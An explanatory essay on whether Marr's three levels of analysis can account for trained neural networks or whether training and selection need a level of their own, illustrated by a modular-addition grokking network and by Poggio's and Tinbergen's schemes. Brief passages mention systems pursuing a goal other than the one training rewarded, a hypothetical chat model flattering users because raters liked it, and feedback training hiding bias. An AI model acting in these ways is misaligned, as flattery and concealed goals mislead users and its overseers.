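# Levels of explanation for trained neural networks, and whether selection by training needs a level of its own

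## Marr's three levels and how a network comes to be trained

David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist best known for his work on vision, held that understanding a system that processes information requires explaining it at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical form it takes. Cognitive scientists widely adopted the scheme, and several groups have since applied it to artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day language models. The scheme fits these networks awkwardly in one respect, because no engineer writes down the procedure that a network follows. Training produces the procedure by automatically adjusting the network towards a target that people set, using data that people supply. The target and the data clearly help explain why the finished network is as it is, but researchers disagree about where they belong in Marr's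 scheme, if they belong in it at all.

### How training sets the weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then passes each sum through a fixed rule, which commonly turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results, called activations, go to the next layer, until the last layer gives the output. The activations differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same. Large models have billions of weights, which makes the solutions they contain hard to interpret, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

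The weights start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them to improve a quantity called the training objective. For language models the main objective is next-token prediction, which means giving a high probability to the word or word-fragment that comes next in a text. Engineers usually express the objective as a loss, a measure of error that falls as the predictions get better. The training environment is the material on which training measures that loss, including any regularities in the material. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that any theory of what networks learn must somehow incorporate the structure of the data, and treats the question of which statistics of the data matter as an open problem.

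Gradient descent connects the objective to the weights. Each step begins by running the network on training examples and computing the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight separately, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that one weight went up a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and the step ends by moving every weight a small distance against its slope:

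new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.001. The cycle then repeats for thousands or millions of steps. Each step uses only the slopes at (or shortly before) the present weights, with no plan of the finished network, so the random numbers at the start can influence where training ends.

### The cash register

Marr illustrated the levels with the cash register at a supermarket checkout. An explanation at the computational level covers what the machine does and why. The cash register adds, which means it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as 3 and 4 to 7, in any notation. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr pointed to rules that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total bill, and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying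 for each separately. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These rules correspond to the algebraic properties of addition (a zero, commutativity, associativity, inverses), so addition is the operation that suits a shop. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) accordingly describe the computational perspective as concerned with how a mechanism functions in its broader environment.

The algorithmic level concerns how the machine adds, including how it represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a sum exceeds nine. With binary numerals, where thirty-seven is 100101, the carrying rule changes, and Roman numerals require a different method altogether. The implementational level concerns what the digits and the carrying physically consist of, such as positions of a notched metal wheel in an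 old register or voltages in a new one. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as either register.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many procedures can compute the same sums, and many devices can run the same procedure. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, compares the three levels to a program's specification, the program itself, and the hardware.

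Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four "nearly independent" levels, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises those mechanisms. His later three-level scheme combines these two. The number of levels therefore depends on a judgement about which questions are worth keeping apart. A level for training would go at the opposite end, next to the computational level, which addresses the "why".

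### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

In science, "level" also commonly refers to levels of organisation, in which parts make up wholes. Molecules make up cells, which make up organs, and transistors make up logic gates, which make up an adding unit. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, reconstructs Marr's levels as three kinds of question that can all be asked about a part of any size, and argues that they are easily mistaken for levels of organisation. The adding unit inside the register computes something, does so by some procedure, and consists of something, and the same holds for each gate within it. The number of levels of organisation in a system is then an empirical matter, and there is no reason to expect three. *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a book from Cambridge University Press, also distinguishes the two uses. It places the components of a mechanism at a lower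 level than the mechanism, but treats Marr's levels as perspectives, none of which can supply the insights of another.

McClamrock adds that what a part does for the whole depends on both its make-up and its surroundings. In his example, the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Changing the description from "valve" to "choke" adds the part's context but still describes a part of the same size.

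Biologists also distinguish proximate explanations, of how something works, from ultimate explanations, of why it exists. The zoologist Ernst Mayr popularised the distinction in the 1960s. For example, a proximate explanation of why robins sing in spring involves day length, hormones and the muscles of the voice organ, while an ultimate one involves the mates and territory that singing won for their ancestors. Both can be true. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division into how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for and how it evolved, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) suggest that his list may be useful to people who study AI systems. They also note that most research on the inner mechanisms of networks examines them after training, while a newer approach, developmental interpretability, draws inferences from the course of training.

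The objective and the data are the obvious candidates for an ultimate explanation of a trained network. They are also unusually easy to know. A biologist has to reconstruct past selection, but, as Ku and colleagues stress, people wrote down the objective. Natural selection, as Love observes, works with the existing gene pool and cannot design from a clean slate, and gradient descent likewise can only alter the existing weights. The parallel is limited, though, because gradient descent repeatedly corrects a single network, while natural selection sorts among many organisms.

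### One small network, described four ways

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network small enough for all of these questions to have fairly definite answers. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 plus 50 is 37. The network is a transformer, the design that language models use, with a single layer. It takes two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. Four attention heads combine information about the two inputs and feed it to 512 neurons. The reported matrix sizes imply a little over 225,000 weights.

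At the computational level, the network adds modulo 113, and this description is enough to predict its output for any pair of numbers. Addition modulo 113 also obeys all of Marr's shopping rules, since 0 changes nothing, order and grouping make no difference, and every number has another that cancels it. The rules therefore do not single out ordinary addition, contrary to what Marr thought. The network computes this function because the researchers used it to label the training examples, so the "why" half of the computational level leads quickly to training. The computational description does not settle how the network gets its answers, since a table with one stored entry for each of the 12,769 possible pairs would compute the same function.

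The network does not use such a table. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns numbers into angles, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts the idea simply: each input becomes a rotation in the plane, and the network composes the two rotations. In more detail, the network represents the inputs a and b by the values cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It then combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

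cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the angle that belongs to the sum. For each candidate answer c the network forms

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum, 1, exactly when c is the right answer. The wrapping at 113 needs no separate step, because a full turn ends where it began. One frequency would do in principle, but near misses would score almost as well as the truth. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores together exposes it. The network in the main experiment adds up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

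This is the algorithmic description, and it explains how the network can be right about pairs that were absent from its training data. But the procedure could also be carried out with pencil and paper, and it doesn't specify which parts of the network do what. Finding that out requires examining the weights. The embedding matrix, which turns each input number into 128 activations, consists almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. Two attention heads multiply waves together, as the identities require, and the other two mainly amplify them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores is closely approximated by ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

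Such patterns might not affect the network's output, so Nanda and colleagues tested them by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance markedly worse, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Blocking the ten directions made the network do worse than uniform guessing. These results are strong evidence that this network uses the trigonometric procedure, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. However, other training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

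The weights would mean little to someone who did not know the task. McClamrock illustrates the general point with the heart. An investigator who thought its function was to make noise would study the resonance of its chambers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports a similar case in networks that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier analyses had decomposed the networks' weights into waves suited to addition and found a dense mixture of frequencies. Decomposing them into waves suited to multiplication gave a sparse mixture, and the network, trained modulo 113, turned out to use logarithms to reduce multiplication to addition.

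The fourth description covers the training procedure rather than the finished network. Nanda and colleagues picked 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and ran 40,000 steps of gradient descent on the loss over those pairs. They also applied weight decay, which acts as a penalty on large weights. The version they used is separate from the gradient update, and at their settings it shrank every weight by a thousandth of its value at each step.

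The training recipe helps explain why the network contains a general procedure at all. Memorising the answers would have been enough for a low loss on the training pairs, and for a long time the network seemed to do little else. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues argue that the trigonometric procedure solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The results of varying the recipe fit this explanation. Without weight decay or some substitute, the network never generalised. With only 10% or 20% of the pairs, it had not generalised after 40,000 steps, and with 60% or more it generalised straight away. However, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did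 not work as a substitute in any run, whereas dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, did in some. "A penalty on large weights" is therefore too loose a description of what favoured the general procedure.

The recipe also doesn't reveal the cosines or which neurons handle frequency 14. Nor does it determine the frequencies. When the researchers repeated the training from other random starting weights, the same procedure appeared with three or four frequencies, in one case 40, 44 and 53. The recipe also applies equally to the network at step 5,000 and at step 20,000, although the learned function, the mapping the network computes on all inputs, changed in between. Explaining that change requires a developmental explanation, which follows the network through training. Nanda and colleagues distinguish three phases: memorisation, up to about step 1,400; formation of the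 trigonometric procedure, with hardly any outward sign, up to about step 9,400; and a clean-up, up to about step 14,000, in which the memorised answers fade and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

In biologists' terms, the procedure and the weights answer the proximate question, and the recipe is a candidate answer to the ultimate one. The computational level, with its "what" and its "why", seems to address part of each. Researchers and philosophers have taken four positions on explanation by objective and environment: that it already falls under Marr's computational level, that it needs a selection level of its own, that it should replace the lower levels, or that it has no place in explaining how a network works.

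Ku and colleagues put the training objective at the computational level. On their view, Marr's three levels are enough, because asking why a system computes what it does already means asking what shaped it.

Others hold that selection needs a level of its own, because what training favoured in the past can differ from what the network computes now.

A third camp holds that a network's architecture, objective, data and learning rule provide the explanation worth having, and that it is unnecessary to search the weights for a readable algorithm.

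The opposite view is that only the mechanism explains how a network works, and that the objective helps explain how the mechanism came about.

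## The view that three levels are enough

Whether Marr's scheme needs a further level depends on how much the computational level already contains. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) required the theorist to state the mapping from inputs to outputs at that level and to demonstrate that it is appropriate and adequate for the task. For the cash register, he based this demonstration on the shoppers' rules for combining prices. For vision, he looked to facts about the physical world that hold generally and are strong enough to single out a process. If the computational level covers a system's surroundings in this way, a separate level for the training environment may be redundant.

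### Facts about the world in a theory of vision

Marr's theory of stereo vision is a good example. An object appears at slightly different places in the two eyes' images, and this difference, called disparity, is larger for nearer objects. To judge depth from disparity, the visual system must first work out which elements of the two images correspond. If each image contains four identical dots, there are sixteen possible pairs. Only four are correct, and nothing in the images alone favors those four.

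The philosophers Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, describe how Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio specified the function that solves this problem. The function must satisfy uniqueness, which means that a dot in one image matches at most one dot in the other, and continuity, which means that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. Uniqueness alone leaves 24 ways of pairing all four dots, and continuity rules out those that give neighbouring dots very different disparities.

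The two conditions answer the "what" question. Marr then asked why a function that meets them should produce correct matches, and he found the answer in facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, which justifies uniqueness. Matter comes in cohesive objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, which justifies continuity. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity would change almost everywhere. The same neurons could carry out the same procedure there but would no longer find the right matches, so the neurons alone can't explain why the function works.

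Edge detection has the same structure. Suppose a row of points in an image has light intensities 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0. This last list changes sign where the light changes fastest, between 4 and 8. Marr held that the retina computes roughly these second differences in two dimensions, after some blurring, and that later stages detect the changes of sign. The calculation would find steep changes in light in any environment, but it helps with finding objects only because, in our world, such changes often occur along the boundaries of objects.

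### How much the computational level includes

Philosophers disagree about whether such facts are part of the computational theory or an addition to it. Shagrir argued in *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010) that the "why" has an explanatory role of its own. On his account, it shows that the function suits the task because the relations among the representing cells resemble the mathematical relations among the things they represent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate this with the neural integrator, a brainstem network that helps control the eyes. It receives signals about the eye's velocity and integrates them over time to produce signals about its position. For example, an eye that moves at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second turns by 10 degrees. The network integrates, rather than multiplying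 or factorising, because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity.

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, discusses the same network but places the core of the explanation in its mathematical description. She calls this kind of description "environment-neutral" because integration is the same operation in an eye, a thermostat or a textbook. Recognising that a system integrates makes sense of inputs and outputs that might otherwise look like a jumble, and allows predictions beyond the observed cases. Facts about eyes are added afterwards to explain how integrating contributes to looking at things.

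Shagrir and Bechtel object that this reading leaves out half of what Marr asked for. They note that Marr held that theorists had no right to call the sign changes "edges" until they had justified the word. Egan agrees that the calculation would help an animal see in some environments but not others, and she grants in a footnote that Marr's top level also includes the general environmental facts needed to explain the capacity, which narrows the disagreement. But she separates the mathematical description from those facts and regards it as explanatory in its own right.

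But even the mathematical description may depend on the surroundings. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives the example of an electrical gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir connects the gate to touch sensors and a moving arm, and argues that what the voltages stand for outside the gate determines which description explains the arm's movement. Other philosophers use the gate's causal connections or the investigator's purposes to settle such cases.

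Neural networks that do arithmetic raise the same problem. A network that adds modulo 112 also multiplies the non-zero numbers modulo 113 if each input and output k is read as the remainder of 3^k after division by 113. The weights are the same under both readings. The labels on the training data would normally determine which reading applies, and in that case the training environment helps to fix even the "what".

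On the narrower reading, the computational level consists only of a mathematical function, so the objective and the data fall outside it, and anyone who wants to explain a trained network by them must place them elsewhere. The broader reading also includes the reasons why the function suits its surroundings, so the objective and the data can belong to the computational level. Marr's wording supports the broader reading, and Egan's concession brings her close to it.

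But the broader reading doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because explaining why a function is suitable doesn't explain how it came to be there. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared a formula for edge detection, a piece of retina and a silicon chip, and treated all three as alike at the most general level of description. The argument from object boundaries applies equally to the retina, which evolved, and to the chip, which Graham Nudd of the Hughes Research Laboratories built. It therefore cannot by itself explain how either came to compute the function. Shagrir and Bechtel claim that facts about the world partly explain why the visual system computes this function rather than another, but this needs a further premise, such as that evolution or learning tends to produce functions that suit the world.

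### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson built that premise into a method, rational analysis, around 1990. The theorist specifies the system's goal, gives a formal description of the environment to which the system has adapted, and makes as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits. The theorist then derives the optimal behaviour under these conditions, compares it with what people or animals do, and revises the description of the environment if the two disagree.

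Anderson applied the method to memory. Suppose retrieving a memory has a cost C, a needed memory brings a gain G, and p is the probability that a given memory is needed now. An ideal system searches its memories in order of p, from highest to lowest, and stops when pG falls below C. If the gain is ten times the cost, it ignores any memory with less than a one-in-ten chance of being needed. The longer ago people last used a piece of information, the less likely they are to need it, so the ideal system would appear to forget. This explains forgetting without any claim about neurons, but it assumes that human memory has adapted to the demands on it.

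Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish this tradition from Marr's. His theories describe the function a system actually computes, even if in idealised form. Theorists who look for optimal solutions, including those who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, describe the function the system should compute and assume that the real system comes close. Critics including the philosopher Patricia Kitcher have attacked assumptions of optimality in Marr's work too, because evolution often produces something less than the best. Shagrir and Bechtel answer that the "why" does not require optimality. A rule of thumb can succeed because it depends on a real regularity, and the same account explains when it will fail.

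### The training objective as part of the computational level

Ku and colleagues apply this approach to language models. They compare it with the study of bird flight, where aerodynamics explains much about wings before anyone examines muscles and feathers. Their computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and they include the training objective at this level.

With a human being, the goal in the first step of rational analysis is a conjecture. With a language model, engineers wrote it down, and it is possible to calculate what an ideal solution would do. Suppose that in some context the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, and that the model gives "tea" the probability q. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so the average loss is

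−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at q = 0.7, so an ideal predictor reproduces the frequencies in the text. Ku and colleagues infer that language models should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where its probability is irrelevant. They cite experiments with letter-counting and simple ciphers that support this.

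They also argue that predicting text well requires making inferences about the events it describes. Bayesian models would then be a useful standard of comparison even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian reasoning. The framework can accommodate such a system because the system's departures from the standard indicate behaviour that needs explaining at another level.

The standards have to be the right ones, and Ku and colleagues place two different kinds at the computational level. One is next-token prediction, and the other is the axioms of probability, which require that P(A) + P(not A) − 1 equal 0. GPT-4's judgements deviate systematically from zero on combinations of this sort, in ways that resemble the deviations in human judgements. These deviations violate probability theory, but they need not be failures under the training objective, because a perfect predictor of what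 people write will reproduce any incoherent estimates they write down. Whether the deviations call for an algorithmic explanation, and of what kind, may therefore depend on which standard the theorist adopts.

Chat models complicate the matter further because they are trained first to predict text and then on human feedback. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but tended to link the name Julia with home and wedding, and Ben with office and salary. They interpret this as a bias that the later training hides. Whether or not they are right, anyone who explains such a model's behavior by its training objective has to specify which stage of training they mean.

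A separate doubt is how much someone learns about a function from knowing what a network predicts. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) examined surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers use surprisal, often calculated from language models' probabilities, to predict how long readers spend on each word. Many regard the resulting theory as a computational-level account of reading.

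Buxó-Lugo and colleagues measured the probabilities that three models gave to people's completions of sentences, such as "hive" or "swarm" in a sentence about what a man who hated bees feared encountering. The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which both predict the next word, had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then applied the models' last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the earlier layers. In Pythia the probabilities of the completions grew gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply just before the output. The researchers conclude that the models are not interchangeable, and that probabilities taken from them are hard to fit into a computational-level description.

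Marr could have accepted the first conclusion, since two systems can compute nearly the same function by different procedures. The second is a bigger problem for a three-level account of networks. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that a computational-level theory should let researchers identify the function's basic properties and see what its many possible realisations have in common. A list of output probabilities does neither. The training objective specifies an ideal, and running the network gives its outputs one at a time, but researchers still have to work out a general description of the function the network actually computes.

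### Asking the three questions twice

A second way to keep to three levels is to treat the learning process as an information-processing system. It takes data and initial weights as input and produces trained weights as output, so one can ask what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what physical form. One can then ask the same questions about the trained network, which is a separate system.

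*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels in the first way. Its main example is the deep Q-network, a system that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. At the computational level, the system's goal is to choose actions that bring as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning theory expresses this by giving each action a in each situation s a value Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on. Under the Bellman equation, this value must equal the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

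Q-learning, the procedure by which the system pursues the goal, belongs to the algorithmic level. After each action it compares the old estimate of the value with a better-informed one and closes part of the gap:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

The reward just received is r, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α sets how much of the gap between the old and better-informed estimates to close. With an old estimate of 5, a reward of 1, a best next value of 6 and γ = 0.9, the better-informed estimate is 6.4, and an α of 0.1 raises the old estimate to 5.14. Other learning procedures could serve the same goal. Hamrick and Mohamed's implementational level includes the neural network that holds the estimates, its optimiser and the store of past experience from which it learns.

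Hamrick and Mohamed use Marr's three levels to clarify the complaint that a network which plays Breakout doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. The complaint may be about the goal, since the system's task was to collect reward and not to discover objects, or about the kind of network, which perhaps represents objects badly. The two versions call for different remedies, and people who have different versions in mind will misunderstand each other. Hamrick and Mohamed do not claim that their assignments to levels are the only possible ones. They also mention Poggio's later proposal to add learning as a level, but regard Marr's three as a useful place to start.

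Their scheme leaves the trained network itself largely unexplained, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They call the analysis of the learning process "orthogonal" to the question of what the network represents and what algorithm it has learned. In their view, applying Marr's levels to the finished network without interpreting it would be trivial, because one could say only that its activations are the representations and that running it from input to output is the algorithm. They want researchers to find out what properties the activations stand for and what operations the network performs on them. One of their examples is the induction circuit, a part of some language models that searches for an earlier occurrence of the current word fragment and makes whatever followed it a more likely prediction. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs",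 it would favour "ley".

The network that adds modulo 113 is simple enough for both sets of answers to be written down:

| | The learning process | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational level | Find weights that give a low loss on the training pairs | Add modulo 113 |
| Algorithmic level | Gradient descent with weight decay | Turn the numbers into angles and combine them by trigonometric identities |
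| Implementational level | The software and processors that carry out the updates | The embedding matrix, attention heads and neurons |

Six descriptions replace three, but they still answer only three kinds of question. This use of Marr's scheme is legitimate because, as McClamrock argued, the questions apply to a system or part of any size. It also keeps the goal of training separate from the function the network computes.

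One drawback is that using the left-hand column to explain the right-hand one does not fit within any single row. The network adds correctly on unseen pairs partly because of weight decay, which the table lists under the algorithm of learning. The architecture may also influence the result, and Hamrick and Mohamed's scheme places it under the implementation of learning. Explaining what the trained network computes may therefore require all three levels of the learning process. A defender of Marr can call this an ordinary causal explanation that connects two systems. Someone who wants a selection level can reply that this connection is what the level would describe.

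### The gap between the objective and the learned function

Ku and colleagues' version of the view has a more direct problem, because its single set of levels seems to put both the training objective and the learned function at the computational level, though they are different things. The objective scores a whole set of weights by how well the network does on the training data, while the learned function assigns an output to every possible input. Even a perfect score leaves most of the learned function undetermined. In the modular-addition experiment, the training data covered about 3,830 pairs and left out about 8,900, each with 113 possible answers, so 113 to the power of about 8,900 functions fit the training data perfectly. Modular addition is one of these functions, and for thousands of training steps the network computed another of them. Researchers have also trained systems that behave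 competently in new surroundings but towards a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

The word "goal" in descriptions of the computational level makes the gap easy to miss. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a hospital system that predicts when patients will deteriorate, and they state its goal as better outcomes for patients, which is the designers' purpose. The training objective would be something narrower, such as agreement with labels in old medical records, and the function the system learns could differ from both.

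Defenders of the three levels can reply that the computational level has always included separate arguments about what a device computes and why, as Marr said of the cash register. The learned function belongs under "what", and the objective and training environment belong under "why". A mismatch between them is not a problem for this view, because Bechtel and Shagrir already allow that the environment determines computations which a mechanism "may fail to perform". When one appears, the theorist describes the actual function, notes where it departs from the ideal, and looks to the algorithm for the reason, as Ku and colleagues recommend.

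This reply works well for the finished modular-addition network, which computes the function its labels specified. It works less well for the same network at step 5,000, which gave correct answers on the training pairs and mostly wrong ones elsewhere. The objective explains the correct answers on the training pairs. The wrong answers suited no task, so we can't explain them by their suitability, and that part of the function has a "what" but no "why" in Marr's sense.

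The reply also assumes that a system has one environment. Marr could safely assume this because matter was as cohesive for our ancestors as it is for us, so its cohesion can explain both why stereo matching works now and why it was worth having in the past. But a language model learns from one body of text and then answers questions from people who may want something quite different. If a habit raised the model's score in training but now leads it to give users wrong answers, the habit does not suit the model's current environment. The explanation has to refer to the past environment in which training favoured the habit.

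## The view that learning and selection need a level of their own

Tomaso Poggio, who developed the theory of stereo vision with Marr, later decided that three levels were too few. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, finds a "surprising omission" in Marr's book. It explains what the brain computes, but leaves out how an animal learns to compute it and how a species evolves the ability to learn. Poggio's revised list has five levels, from the top down:

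1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

The highest level had changed once before. When Poggio and Werner Reichardt wrote about the fly's visual system in 1976, it was the animal's behaviour, and Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. Poggio thinks any complete list of levels is somewhat arbitrary. He wants his own to reflect what scientists now count as understanding, which changes over time. For example, biologists were once satisfied to identify the gene responsible for a disease, but they now expect an account of the network of chemical reactions the gene takes part in.

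### Why learning might be deeper than what was learned

Poggio suggests that a description of a learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions may be "deeper and more useful" than a description of what the system learned. This is partly because engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it will end up using. Similarly, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand their learning algorithms.

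This shows that the knowledge is useful, but people can produce things they don't understand. Anyone who follows the recipe for the modular-addition network can produce another one that works without knowing that it adds by composing rotations. Poggio accepts something close to this, since he says that full understanding requires every level and that a theory of vision should make predictions at several of them.

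His theory of the visual cortex provides a better reason. Poggio estimates how many distinguishable images a single object can produce. Shifting it around within a visual field ten degrees wide gives more than 1,000. Turning it in depth multiplies this by another 1,000, and rotating it in the plane of the image and changing its size multiply it by 10 each:

10³ × 10³ × 10 × 10 = 10⁸

By contrast, people can probably tell apart no more than about 1,000 kinds of dog, so most of the variation a learner faces comes from viewpoint. If the visual system first turned each image into a description that does not depend on viewpoint, it might learn to recognise a face from one example instead of about a hundred million. Poggio conjectures that the visual cortex works in many successive stages because they provide such a description.

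If he is right, the stages exist because animals have to learn from few examples. We cannot infer this from the function an adult computes, because an animal that needed a hundred million examples of each face could end up recognising the same faces. So an explanation of the stages has to include learning. It does not follow that learning should have a level above the computational one. In remarks that Poggio printed at the end of his paper, two of his colleagues doubted that it should.

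### Two objections

Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on shape recognition, replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. He drew separate columns for learning and vision. Hamrick and Mohamed later took a similar approach, analysing a machine's learning process as a system in its own right.

Nishihara's diagram shows that Poggio's list is flawed because the list puts a process of change on top of three descriptions of one system. But the diagram's separate columns leave out how learning shapes the system, which is the subject of Poggio's conjecture about the cortex. In that conjecture, he derives the stages of the visual system from the number of examples available to the learner.

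Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was "just a specific learning algorithm". If so, learning and evolution would be two possible answers to a question at the algorithmic level, and neither would be a level itself. The two processes are much alike, since both change a system in response to how well it performs. But in Poggio's account, evolution supplies the learning algorithm and the assumptions an animal starts with, and learning works within them.

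Neural networks have a similar nesting. Engineers try out architectures and learning rates and keep the ones that work, while gradient descent sets the weights inside each network. Even if one search algorithm did both jobs, it would make sense to ask separately why a network has twelve layers and why it has its particular weights. Leibo's question does raise a different problem for Poggio, which is where the list of levels should stop. Some process also shaped the engineers' search, and one could add a sixth level for it on the same grounds.

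Leibo also could not see how anyone would give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning or evolution. The modular-addition network supports his doubt, because its training recipe does not determine which frequencies it uses. Even if the recipe included the exact starting weights and the software, someone would have to run the training to find out what the network was like. If a level must allow a complete description, selection is not a level in Marr's sense, although it may still be a distinct kind of explanation. Poggio granted that other ways of revising the list might be "logically better".

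Poggio still holds that learning needs its own level. The notes for a later podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, describe it as a "crucial fourth level" that he has added, but do not mention evolution as a fifth. According to the notes, he is now trying to explain how deep networks learn useful representations efficiently, although in 2012 he thought such networks were probably "just a distraction".

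### Tinbergen's questions, applied to machines

Biologists distinguish kinds of explanation without having to rank them. Tinbergen's four questions about a behaviour concern its mechanism, development, function and evolution. The first two are proximate and the last two are ultimate. Only the questions about development and evolution call for a history. Explaining how a young bird learns its song, or how the song descended from those of earlier species, requires a history, but explaining how the voice organ works or what advantage singing gives does not.

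Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, propose studying machines much as ethologists study animals, using an adapted version of the four questions. The table pairs one of their examples for each question with the closest part of Marr's scheme.

| Question | Example for a machine | Closest part of Marr's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How a poker program represents the game and evaluates its options | The algorithmic and implementational levels |
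| Development | Which labelled images the engineers used to train a classifier | None, if the scheme describes only the finished machine |
| Function | How holding users' attention helps a social media site to stay in business | Part of the "why" at the computational level |
| Evolution | Which features an algorithm attends to because they mattered in early applications | None |

The two schemes overlap less than the table may suggest. Mechanism covers both of Marr's lower levels, so a biologist can answer the mechanism question without separating a procedure from its physical implementation. Marr's "what" has no counterpart among the four questions, which start from a behaviour already described.

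Function resembles Marr's "why", but Marr asked whether a computation suits its surroundings, while Rahwan and colleagues ask what makes a machine common. An excellent design can still be rare, for example because a patent stops other firms from copying it.

Evolution covers features that survive from earlier designs. The human hand, for example, evolved from the fin of a bony fish, and its internal structure still reflects this although it is no longer used for swimming. He and colleagues try to fit more of this history into Marr's scheme by including the objectives that shape a system and the rules by which it learns among the questions for the computational level. As in Ku and colleagues' version, that level then covers both what a network does now and how it came to do it.

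Rahwan and colleagues classify training as development. They treat the choice of data and architecture as part of how an individual machine acquires its behaviour, and they place selection later, when people buy, copy or abandon whole systems. This fits gradient descent, which corrects a single individual, as an animal's learning does. Those who want a selection level for training rely instead on its resemblance to natural selection, because training favours whatever improves the score.

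The four questions can at least help distinguish different environments. Suppose a chat model flatters people because the raters who judged its answers in training liked flattery. The raters' preference explains how the flattery developed. The flattery's present function depends on the model's customers, who may find it tiresome, and its evolution may include rating guidelines that the company reused from an earlier model.

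### Explaining a solution by the lack of alternatives

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that evolution, learning and gradient descent all shape a system as if for a purpose. They argue that this gives researchers a way to understand systems too complicated to follow step by step.

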